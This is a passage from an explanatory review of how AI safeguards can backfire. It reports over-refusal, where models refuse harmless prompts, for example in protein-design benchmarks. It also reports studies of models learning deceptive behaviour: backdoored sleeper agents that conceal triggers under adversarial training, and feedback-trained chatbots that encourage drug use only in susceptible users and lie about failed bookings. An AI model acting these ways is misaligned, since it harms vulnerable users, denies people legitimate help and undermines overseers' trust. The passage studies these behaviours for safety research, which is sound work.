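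A comparison within the same study better shows how much performance on harmless prompts suffers when protection improves. Four general language models acted as guardrails, first with a simple instruction and then with a detailed one that defined each kind of harm. The detailed instruction raised their average scores on attacks by 1.5 to 7.7 points out of 100, while their average scores on harmless prompts changed by between −2.4 and +0.1 points. Three of the four models did worse on harmless prompts, but they lost fewer points there than they gained on attacks. Also asking the models to reason step by step made them much slower, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet took about eight seconds per prompt.

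### Learning the wrong cue

Röttger and colleagues blame over-refusal on "lexical overfitting", in which models react too strongly to particular words. Llama 2 often identified a question as being about a video game but still refused to explain how to kill someone in it. Training that concentrates on dangerous subjects could make this worse if a model can succeed on the examples by detecting the subject's vocabulary.

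A good test of this holds the task constant and changes only the danger. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) wrote 47 sets of three protein-design prompts. The prompts in each set asked for the same work, one on an ordinary human protein, one on a protein from a more dangerous organism, and one on either a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled organisms. They checked that prompts at the three levels of danger did not differ in length or technical vocabulary, and sent every prompt to 19 models five times.

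Flat refusals ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% of responses, depending on the model. To see whether refusals followed the danger, Weidener and colleagues used Youden's index:

*J* = share of risky prompts refused − share of harmless prompts refused.

A model scores zero if it refuses every prompt or refuses none. Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.787, although six models refused more often overall. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting the risky prompts. In a small supplementary test, it refused 91.7% of the harmless prompts. The stricter model apparently gave biologists fewer useful answers without providing any more protection on these tasks.

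Even the riskiest prompts described research that a legitimate laboratory might do, so a high score shows that a model distinguishes between proteins, not that every refusal was right. Weidener and colleagues also attribute Anthropic's high refusal rates more to its service as a whole than to the models' parameters. A filter that blocks the general subject would produce the same pattern, and Anthropic may accept this to stop attacks that the benchmark did not include.

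A model can also learn to recognise the form of an attack instead of the harm in it, which may be why some models in the MLCommons test gave safer replies under attack than to plain prompts. In the best-known experiment on this problem, *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to misbehave only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. They then used adversarial training, which means finding prompts that provoke bad behaviour and training the model to behave well on them. The models stopped misbehaving on those prompts but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared. The training had apparently taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely, which made the bad behaviour harder to find.

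The researchers had planted that behaviour on purpose, so the experiment shows that adversarial training can hide a problem, not that ordinary safety training creates one. Jordan cites 2025 research that found that models represent the decision to refuse separately from their assessment of whether a request is harmful. If so, training could strengthen refusals without improving a model's judgement of harm, even when nobody has planted a flaw. Nobody has shown that targeted training makes current commercial models overlook plainly worded dangerous requests, and the high refusal rates on such requests suggest that it generally does not.

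### Harm aimed at susceptible users

Ordinary incentives can also produce a hidden trigger. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models to earn positive ratings from users and found that the models learned to treat susceptible people differently from everyone else.

The researchers started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave its replies the equivalent of a thumbs up or thumbs down. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model on those ratings. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drug use. Some simulated users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them, and the rest rewarded sound advice.

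The model learned to encourage susceptible users and advise the others properly, even when only 2% of users were susceptible. It distinguished the two groups using background details in the conversation, and did not need a description that openly called the user gullible.

An average safety score would barely change if a model harmed only a small group of users. Suppose a model gives harmful advice to 90% of susceptible users and to nobody else. If 2% of users are susceptible, the overall rate is 0.02 × 90%, or 1.8%. The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, but those tests included no susceptible users.

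User feedback caused this harm, and Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards to prevent it. Both sometimes backfired. First, they mixed general safety examples into each round of training. Even when these made up as much as 75% of the training data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. But they improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so a developer relying on those tests could have concluded that the problem was under control.

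The second remedy was to have another model remove conversations with harmful replies from the training data. This often helped, but in some settings it made the manipulation subtler. In one, the chatbot had to book tickets with a tool that kept failing. Without the filter, it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. With the filter, it stopped telling that lie and learned to talk users out of booking, a less obvious form of deception that the filtering model was less likely to notice and that still earned rewards.

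This is experimental evidence that a safeguard can make harm harder to detect, but it doesn't show that users ended up worse off than they would have been without the safeguard. A chatbot that discourages a booking may do less damage than one that invents a booking. Which does more damage overall depends on what happens after release, when a developer might catch the invented bookings quickly but miss the discouragement for months.

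The study's main weakness is that its users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues accept that some of the settings are unrealistic. Harmful behaviour also emerged in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Williams and colleagues also point to a study by Wen and colleagues from the same period, in which models trained on human feedback learned to mislead real people who were checking the models' answers to factual and coding questions. However, those people were not vulnerable, and the stakes were lower.

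Transluce's tests of crisis conversations are somewhat reassuring about recent commercial models. But the remaining failures, such as helping with farewell notes, were less obvious, and a test can miss behaviour that appears only with users unlike the simulated ones.

### Protection that does not last

Companies often train a safety-trained model further for their own purposes, which can weaken its safeguards. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) asked whether the examples used in the original safety training affect how much of the protection remains.

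They took the original Llama 2 7B model, which has no safety training, and taught it to follow instructions using ordinary conversations together with safety examples. These came from a collection of 7,774 harmful prompts paired with safe answers. To choose which ones to use, they compared the model's internal representation of each safety example with its representations of the data for later training. The measure was cosine similarity,

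similarity(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|),

which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. One version of the model learned from the most similar safety examples, another from the least similar and a third from a random selection. All three then had the same further training.

The table shows the share of unsafe answers after further training on harmless data, either general instructions or summaries of conversations. In the rows marked "with reminders", that training also included some safety examples.

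| Later training | All safety examples | 5,000 most similar | 5,000 random | 5,000 least similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions | 32.33% | 44.67% | 41.33% | 39.67% |
| General instructions, with reminders | 21.67% | 27.67% | 23.00% | 17.33% |
| Summaries | 29.67% | 39.00% | 36.67% | 35.67% |
| Summaries, with reminders | 2.67% | 4.33% | 3.33% | 2.00% |

The models trained on the least similar examples were safer in every row. The largest difference from the most similar examples was 10.33 percentage points, in the second row. Hsiung and colleagues suggest that a model trained on a narrow range of safety examples overfits when later training data is similar, and that this weakens its safeguards.

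The main tests used the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and also covered harmful training data and smaller safety sets. The least similar examples did better in 31 of 32 comparisons. The exception was a model later trained on openly harmful data with no added defence. But the comparisons are not independent, because many used the same safety examples or the same later training. Some of the gaps are also no larger than the nine points by which Fraser and colleagues' results differed between random seeds.

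For the larger model, part of the difference existed before any further training, so it was not all due to lost durability. Its unsafe-response rate started at 16.67% with the 5,000 most similar examples and 10.33% with the least similar. The smaller model's rates started almost equal, at 7.00% and 6.67%, so its results are better evidence about durability.

Suppose a company expects hospitals to adapt its model and therefore fills the safety training with medical examples. If those examples resemble the hospitals' own data, the protection might wear off sooner than it would with more varied examples. This is an inference, because Hsiung and colleagues did not select examples by risk. They did find that, without reminders, protection from the full set of safety examples usually lasted better than protection from any selection from it. This suggests adding targeted examples to a broad set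 instead of replacing the broad set with them.

### Where refused users go

A safeguard could also backfire if the people it turns away do more harm, or come to more harm, somewhere else. They might ask about a related subject that the safeguard does not cover, or put the same request to another model, such as a downloadable one in BioTIER that refused hardly any of the dangerous prompts.

Displacement usually makes a safeguard less effective without making it harmful. Let *d* be the share of refused users who go elsewhere, *h* the average harm if the first system had answered and *k* the average harm from the alternative. Refusing makes matters worse only when

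*d* × *k* > *h*.

If 60% of refused users go elsewhere and the alternative does equal harm, the refusal still prevents 40% of the harm. It backfires only if the alternative does more than 1.67 times as much harm per user. That seems unlikely for someone seeking weapons information from a weaker model, although the first company loses the chance to notice repeated attempts and close the account.

A person in distress who leaves a cautious chatbot after a cold refusal might turn to one that encourages a delusion. Models differed greatly in how much they encouraged delusions in the simulated conversations from New York and London. But the person might instead turn to a friend or a doctor, in which case the refusal has helped.

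None of the studies of refusals described here followed real users from one system to another, so the size of *d* is unknown for attackers and for people in crisis. Displacement does happen, since Hugging Face switched to models it could run itself after leading models refused to help with its defence. But Hugging Face is one company with unusual technical skill and a legitimate purpose. Measuring displacement would require following the same people across several services, because one company's records show only that a user has stopped asking.

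### How the wording of a refusal affects people

The nearest experimental evidence concerns whether people say they would come back. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people in the United States rated 3,840 pairs of questions and replies. Each question was worded neutrally and came with an assigned motive. For instance, a participant asking for classic jokes might be compiling a light-hearted book or looking for material to offend people.

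Each reply was either a full answer or one of four kinds of refusal: a flat refusal, a refusal with a reason, an offer of related information, or what Zheng and colleagues call partial compliance, which meant giving general information without usable details or disclosing the omission. Participants rated each reply on seven-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness, frustration and their willingness to use the model again.

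Participants liked full answers best, even when their assigned motive was malicious. They rated flat refusals worst, particularly on helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to return. Partial compliance lowered every positive rating less than half as much as a flat refusal did. The assigned motive alone had almost no effect compared with whether the reply matched what the participant expected.

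Zheng and colleagues tested nine language models and found that they used partial compliance, the form of refusal people preferred, less often than other forms. Many of the reward models that developers use to score answers during training gave it low scores too. But participants also preferred full answers to malicious requests, so their preferences don't measure safety.

The experiment supports the idea that flat refusals could push people away, but it did not test whether they actually leave. Participants were acting out assigned motives, saw one prepared reply at a time and had nothing at stake. None was seeking help in a crisis. Someone who has just disclosed suicidal thoughts might react far more strongly to a refusal than someone who wanted a joke, or might be less able to look for an alternative.

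Partial compliance may also be the wrong approach for those users, because it hides that the chatbot is withholding something. A person could take a vague reply about medication as complete and act on it. In the experiment, giving a reason for declining did slightly better than offering related information, especially on transparency. A chatbot can do both and also ask whether the person is safe.

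Older models did little of this. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) examined 144 bare refusals from GPT-4o and found that 72% were identical. On emotionally charged requests, the model occasionally expressed sympathy before declining with the usual sentence. Newer models vary their wording more and give reasons. *ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes adjusting a model's internal activity as it answers, so that it still refuses but adds an explanation and constructive alternatives. For someone in crisis, a useful alternative would have to include a way to reach another person. These studies did not test whether a better-worded refusal makes people more likely to contact someone.

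## What targeted interventions in other fields have found

Hospitals, companies, colleges and courts also have to decide whether to concentrate help on the people most likely to have a bad outcome. Researchers can test that choice with randomised trials, which assign an intervention by lot and compare the people who get it with those who don't. The results help explain why a sensible-looking targeting rule can fail, but they can't be used to predict what a particular AI safeguard will do, because they differ on whether people at the highest risk gain most.

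### Less effect at the highest risk

The clearest evidence comes from efforts to get students to renew their applications for federal financial aid. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) analysed two trials at community colleges of the City University of New York. In 2017, half of 25,167 students who had not yet renewed got extra reminders by text and email. Of those who got them, 43% applied by the priority deadline, compared with 37% of those who didn't. In a second trial in 2018, with 40,638 students, the shares were 50% and 38%.

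Suppose a college could remind only half of its students. An obvious choice would be the half least likely to apply otherwise. Athey and colleagues used the 2017 trial to estimate how this rule and several others would have performed. Chance had decided who got reminders, so whatever the rule, about half of the students had already received what it would have given them. In its simplest form, the estimate is

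application rate under a rule = average of (*Y* × *M* / *p*).

Here *Y* is 1 if a student applied and 0 if not, *M* is 1 if the student's actual treatment matched the rule and 0 if not, and *p* is the probability of that treatment, which was one half in this trial.

| Half of the students who get reminders | Share of the benefit of reminding everyone |
|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 50% |
| Least likely to apply without a reminder | Less than a third |
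| Largest effect, estimated from all student characteristics | 68% |
| Largest effect, estimated from the chance of applying | About 75% |

Reminding the students who seemed to need it most worked less well than reminding students chosen at random. Reminding those most likely to apply worked much better, and the best rule gave priority to students with a middling likelihood of applying.

That rule assumed a reminder multiplies every student's odds of applying by the same amount. If it multiplies them by 1.3, a student with a 5% chance of applying rises to 6.4%, one with a 50% chance to 56.5%, and one with a 95% chance to 96.1%. The gain is largest in the middle because students with a low chance are too far from applying and those with a high chance have little room to improve. Athey and colleagues suggest that a weak nudge works best on people who are already close to acting. Many of the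 students it affected least had dropped out of college. They found no evidence that reminders put anyone off applying, so the poor rule only wasted reminders.

Companies have a similar problem with customers who may leave. They usually make retention offers to the customers most likely to go. *Retention Futility* (Ascarza, 2018) tested this practice in two field experiments and found that these customers were not necessarily the best targets. Choosing customers by how strongly they responded to the offer worked significantly better. The American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O’Dell Award for Retention Futility* puts the reduction in customers leaving at 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points. In some cases, targeting the customers most likely to leave made more of them leave.

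*A Causal Machine Learning Framework for Predicting Preventable Hospital Readmissions* (Marafino, Schuler and colleagues, 2020) found the same pattern in hospital patients, though the evidence is weaker. The study examined nearly 1.6 million stays at 21 Californian hospitals run by Kaiser Permanente. From 2016, the hospitals began giving extra follow-up to patients whose predicted risk of readmission or death within 30 days was at least 25%. A case manager phoned them at home and arranged an early visit to their doctor. Patients at 45% or above got more frequent calls.

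The estimated benefit was largest for patients at about 15% to 35% risk and smaller for those at higher risk, even though the riskiest patients received the most help. Marafino and colleagues then estimated one year's results if the hospitals chose patients by predicted benefit, taking the same share from each risk band. The last column is calculated from their totals.

| Patients who get the programme | Number of patients | Readmissions prevented | Patients per readmission prevented |
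|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk of 25% or more (current rule) | 39,985 | 1,246 | 32 |
| Top 10% by predicted benefit | 18,993 | 1,461 | 13 |
| Top 20% by predicted benefit | 39,648 | 2,478 | 16 |
| Top 50% by predicted benefit | 102,534 | 4,458 | 23 |

With the same number of patients, the benefit-based rule would prevent about twice as many readmissions. The paper's summary says "nearly four times as many", but that figure requires including two and a half times as many patients. The 62,886 patients added between the last two rows would prevent 1,980 readmissions, or one for every 32 patients, which is no better than the current programme.

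Even the doubling is an untested forecast. The hospitals did not randomise the programme, and no patient below 25% risk received it. The estimates for those patients therefore depend on what happened to riskier patients who resembled them in other ways. For patients above 25%, the method's total closely matched an earlier estimate made another way, but that match can't confirm the forecasts for lower-risk patients.

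The programme also seemed to raise readmissions for some very ill patients, by up to 2.5 points in one set of examples. Marafino and colleagues do not assume that this was harmful. The case manager may have taught patients to recognise symptoms that needed treatment, in which case they were right to return to hospital. Counting every readmission as a failure would therefore be misleading, as would an AI safety test that counts every refusal as a success, even when the request was harmless.

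### More effect at higher risk

Doctors often have good reason to treat the riskiest patients first. If a drug removes the same share of bad outcomes in everyone, then

absolute benefit = baseline risk × share of bad outcomes removed.

A drug that prevents a quarter of heart attacks will prevent ten in every hundred people at 40% risk, but only one in every hundred at 4% risk. If it also causes a serious side effect in two people in a hundred in both groups, it is clearly worth taking for the first group and probably not for the second. Over-refusal can work like the side effect. A filter that blocks the same share of harmless requests on every subject does more good than harm only on subjects that are dangerous enough.

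Whether risk predicts benefit depends on whether the treatment acts on the cause of the risk. Marafino and colleagues note that giving donor livers to the patients most likely to die within three months saves the most years of life. With joint replacements, a high risk of death is a reason to withhold the operation, because recovery takes about a year and patients who die within that year never get the full benefit.

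The share of bad outcomes that treatment prevents may also vary between patients. Inoue, Athey and Tsugawa (2023) used data from two randomised trials of intensive blood pressure treatment to compare choosing patients by high blood pressure with choosing them by high estimated benefit. Choosing by estimated benefit prevented considerably more cardiovascular disease. But blood pressure is only one part of a person's risk, so the result is stronger evidence against relying on a single measurement than against treating people at high overall risk.

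In criminal justice, the risk principle holds that intensive rehabilitation should go to the people most likely to reoffend, and that people at low risk should get little or none. In a Canadian study by Bonta, Wallace-Capretta and Rooney (2000), 32% of higher-risk offenders reoffended after an intensive treatment programme, compared with 51% of similar offenders who did not receive it. Among lower-risk offenders, 32% reoffended after the programme and 15% without it. A common explanation is that such programmes bring low-risk people into contact with more serious offenders and interrupt the jobs and family ties that keep them out of trouble.

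This is the opposite of the student result, and it holds on any scale, because the programme seemed to help one group and harm the other. An average would have hidden both effects, since with equal numbers of higher-risk and lower-risk people, the overall reoffending rate would have been 33% without the programme and 32% with it. However, the study was small and did not assign people at random, so the treated and untreated people may have differed in other ways.

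The principle also depends on what the programme does. In supervised release, a court frees someone before trial under conditions that range from counselling to electronic monitoring. Liu and colleagues describe the evidence on it as mixed. Closer monitoring can make matters worse by catching more people breaking minor conditions, while support may not be enough for people with severe problems. Official guidance recommends using the least restrictive conditions that will work, but also recommends directing limited resources to the people judged least likely to succeed. These goals conflict if the people at highest risk gain little.

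### No stable relation

Sharma and Wilder looked for a general pattern by applying one method to five randomised trials:

- large grants to very poor families in India, with household spending as the outcome
- an American job training programme, with income as the outcome
- a licorice solution for sore throats after surgery
- acupuncture for chronic headaches
- small school classes in Tennessee, with kindergarten test scores as the outcome

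For each trial, they trained a model on the people who did not get the intervention. It predicted how anyone with given characteristics would fare without help, which is that person's baseline risk. They then needed an estimate of each person's benefit, although each person had experienced only one of the two possible outcomes. To get one, they started from a prediction and corrected it with the real result:

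estimated outcome under *A* = predicted outcome under *A* + (actual outcome − predicted outcome under *A*) / probability of receiving *A*.

The correction applies only if the person received *A*, and otherwise the prediction is unchanged. Suppose a model predicts that a pupil will score 900 in a small class and 880 in a regular one, and each pupil had a 50% chance of being in either. The pupil was in a small class and scored 920. The estimate for the small class is 900 + 20/0.5 = 940, the estimate for the regular class stays at 880, and the estimated benefit is 60 points. That estimate is far too noisy to be useful for one child. But the errors tend to cancel over many children, so Sharma and Wilder averaged the estimates of people with similar baseline risk and plotted how benefit changed as risk rose.

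In most of the trials, people at higher risk seemed to benefit somewhat more. In the job training trial, the benefit was almost the same at every level of risk. The margins of error were wide in every trial, and people with the same baseline risk differed a great deal in how much they gained. Targeting by risk tended to do better than choosing at random, but the difference was never statistically clear. In the student trial, by contrast, targeting by risk did worse than choosing at random.

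Benefit-based targeting did much better in a simulation that gave it unusually good information. Sharma and Wilder ranked people by individual benefit estimates that included each person's actual outcome. This rule beat risk-based targeting in all five trials. It usually still did at least as well after they removed up to 40% of cases in a way that hid part of the benefit. To prefer targeting by risk, a policymaker would typically have had to value a gain to someone at the 75th percentile of risk at least 4.5 times as much as the same gain to someone at the 25th.

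No agency could use that rule, because agencies have to choose people before knowing their outcomes. Some of the rule's advantage also comes from using people's actual outcomes both to rank them and to score the ranking. When Sharma and Wilder predicted benefit only from characteristics known in advance, targeting by predicted benefit clearly beat risk-based targeting only in the class-size trial. The other trials were too small, or recorded too little about each person, to show who would gain. An agency with similarly limited data could switch to benefit-based targeting and see no improvement.

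Liu and colleagues accept that helping the neediest may be a goal in its own right, but they want an agency with that goal to say so openly and to investigate how much total benefit it gives up. The moral case for helping the neediest first applies more easily to a user in a suicidal crisis than to an attacker, who has no claim to extra attention from a safeguard.

### A success that was not one

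The trial of a well-known programme in Camden, New Jersey, shows how easily an intervention aimed at the highest-risk people can look effective. The programme served patients with several chronic illnesses who were repeatedly in hospital. After they left hospital, nurses, social workers and health workers visited them, arranged appointments and helped with their medicines. Doctors and journalists praised the programme as a way to give the costliest patients better care for less money.

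*Health Care Hotspotting* (Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) reported a randomised trial with 800 of these patients. Within 180 days, 62.3% of those in the programme were readmitted to hospital, compared with 61.7% of those who received only ordinary care. Because everyone had been in hospital at the start, a before-and-after comparison of the programme group would have shown a drop of about 38 percentage points, but that drop was regression to the mean. A developer who adds a filter and retests only last month's failures can be misled in the same way.

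### A retention campaign that drove customers away

Camden's programme apparently did little for readmissions, whereas a South American phone company's attempt to keep customers by recommending better plans made them more likely to leave. In *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations*, Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher (2016) describe an experiment they ran with the company on 64,147 customers who regularly spent more than their monthly plan covered. The company phoned 54,089 of them, chosen at random, recommended a plan that had a higher monthly fee but would have saved them money, and offered a $15 monthly credit for three months if they switched.

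Over the next three months, 10.0% of the customers in the group the company phoned left, compared with 6.4% of the others. Ascarza and colleagues offer two explanations. The call may have broken a habit, because a customer who learns that changing plans is easy may also look at other companies. Among people who turned the offer down, 8.2% later changed plans, compared with 6.5% of those the company never called. The call may also have reminded people how much they had been overspending.

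The damage varied between customers. The table shows the share who left.

| Customers | Not called | Called | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady monthly spending | 6.1% | 8.8% | 2.7 |
| Variable monthly spending | 6.7% | 11.5% | 4.8 |
| Spending rising | 6.6% | 9.0% | 2.4 |
| Spending falling | 6.3% | 10.9% | 4.6 |

Variable and falling spending are standard warning signs that a customer may leave, and Ascarza and colleagues conclude that the campaign did most harm to customers already at risk. The column for customers the company didn't call barely supports that conclusion. Without a call, people with falling spending left slightly less often than people with rising spending. The warning signs therefore predicted who would react badly to a call better than they predicted who would leave without one. Of the two differences in the table, only the one for variable spending was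 statistically clear at the usual 5% level.

The campaign's harm was among the 53,261 customers who declined the offer. Only 828 accepted, and 5.9% of them left, compared with 6.4% of customers the company never called. That comparison makes the campaign look successful, but people who planned to leave had little reason to accept a new plan, so those who accepted were already more likely to stay.

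### How AI safeguards compare

AI safeguards share some of the problems that made these interventions disappoint, but developers can also run tests that no hospital could.

| | Other fields | AI safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting risk and benefit | Existing records show who does badly, but benefit usually takes an experiment to estimate | Benchmarks show where a system fails, but benefit takes a comparison with and without the safeguard |
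| Averages | A small average effect can combine help for some people with harm to others | A better average can hide an attack or subject on which the safeguard made things worse |
| Seeing both outcomes | Each person gets the intervention or does not | A tester can send the same prompt to both versions |
| Reaction to the intervention | Most people do not set out to defeat it | Attackers look for whatever it misses |
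| Covering everyone | Staff time and money often make this impossible | Often cheap in computing, but it can cause over-refusal |
| Severity | Outcomes within one programme are often similar in seriousness | Outcomes range from a rude joke to help with a weapon |

The main lesson for AI safeguards is that a high failure rate is a reason to investigate, but it can't show whether the next safeguard will work. A mild reminder had less effect on students who had dropped out, and a short safety instruction may likewise have less effect on subjects where a model nearly always gives unsafe answers. The instruction might mostly change answers to prompts that the model already refuses about half the time, while the worst prompts need stronger measures, such as a dedicated classifier. The student result should not discourage anyone from protecting grave subjects, because the weapons classifiers show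 that a strong safeguard can have a very large effect on inputs that defeat ordinary training.

Failure rates are still useful for estimating benefit. The best rule in the student trial used only each student's predicted chance of applying, along with trial data on how much a reminder changed that chance. A developer could do the same by testing a new safeguard on a random sample of prompts, measuring how its effect varies with the original failure rate, and using the result to decide where else to apply it. This needs much less data than estimating a separate effect for every kind of request. The estimates would be wrong if two kinds of request had the same failure rate but responded very differently to the safeguard, so subjects where failures could cause grave harm need their own tests.

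Running the same prompt through both versions makes that test more precise. If *b* is the share of prompts that a safeguard turns from unsafe to safe, *c* is the share it turns from safe to unsafe, and *n* is the number of independent prompts, the effect is *b* − *c* and its standard error is

SE = √[(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²) / *n*].

In Afrasyab's test of a cautious instruction, the answer improved in 348 of 1,200 pairs and got worse in 52. The net effect is 24.7 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.5 if the pairs are treated as independent. Two separate groups of 1,200 questions would have given a standard error of 1.9, and each group would have needed about 60% more questions to bring it down to 1.5. Pairing also lets researchers see which answers got worse.

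Attackers adapt to AI safeguards, so even a precise estimate of a safeguard's effect can go out of date. Trials in other fields often don't have this problem. Students, for example, don't try to defeat a college's reminders to apply for aid, so a trial of those reminders can guide policy for years if people and programmes stay much the same. An AI developer has to repeat the test against people who know about the safeguard and are trying to beat it.

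Cost also affects whether targeting is worthwhile. Kaiser Permanente could not have a case manager phone every patient. But reminders are cheap, and no group of students seemed to be worse off for getting them, so a college could sensibly send them to everyone. The same goes for a guardrail that adds about 1% to computing costs, as long as it rarely blocks harmless requests. Targeting matters more for safeguards that are scarce or do damage when used widely, such as expert testing and very strict filters.

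The comparison is weakest on severity. Marafino and colleagues could count every readmission as equally costly because the average stay was about five days for patients at any risk between 5% and 50%. Companies can't treat all customers as equally valuable, and *Managing Churn to Maximize Profits* describes a method that ranks them by how much an offer would change the company's profit from each one. In two field experiments, campaigns based on this method earned significantly more than those based on competing methods. The equivalent for an AI safeguard is to rank kinds of request by how much harm the safeguard would prevent in each.

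A ratio of 4.5 is large when comparing the welfare of two families, but help in making a nerve agent is far more than 4.5 times as harmful as a cruel limerick. Severity can therefore justify putting the gravest cases first far more often for AI safeguards than for social programmes, provided the safeguard has some effect on grave requests.

AI developers could easily make the phone company's mistake. After a refusal, some users rephrase, some accept an alternative, and some leave. Measuring satisfaction or safety only among those who stay is like studying only the 828 customers who accepted the phone company's offer. To find out whether the refusal helped, a developer would have to compare everyone who received one with similar users who got a different response, including those who never came back.
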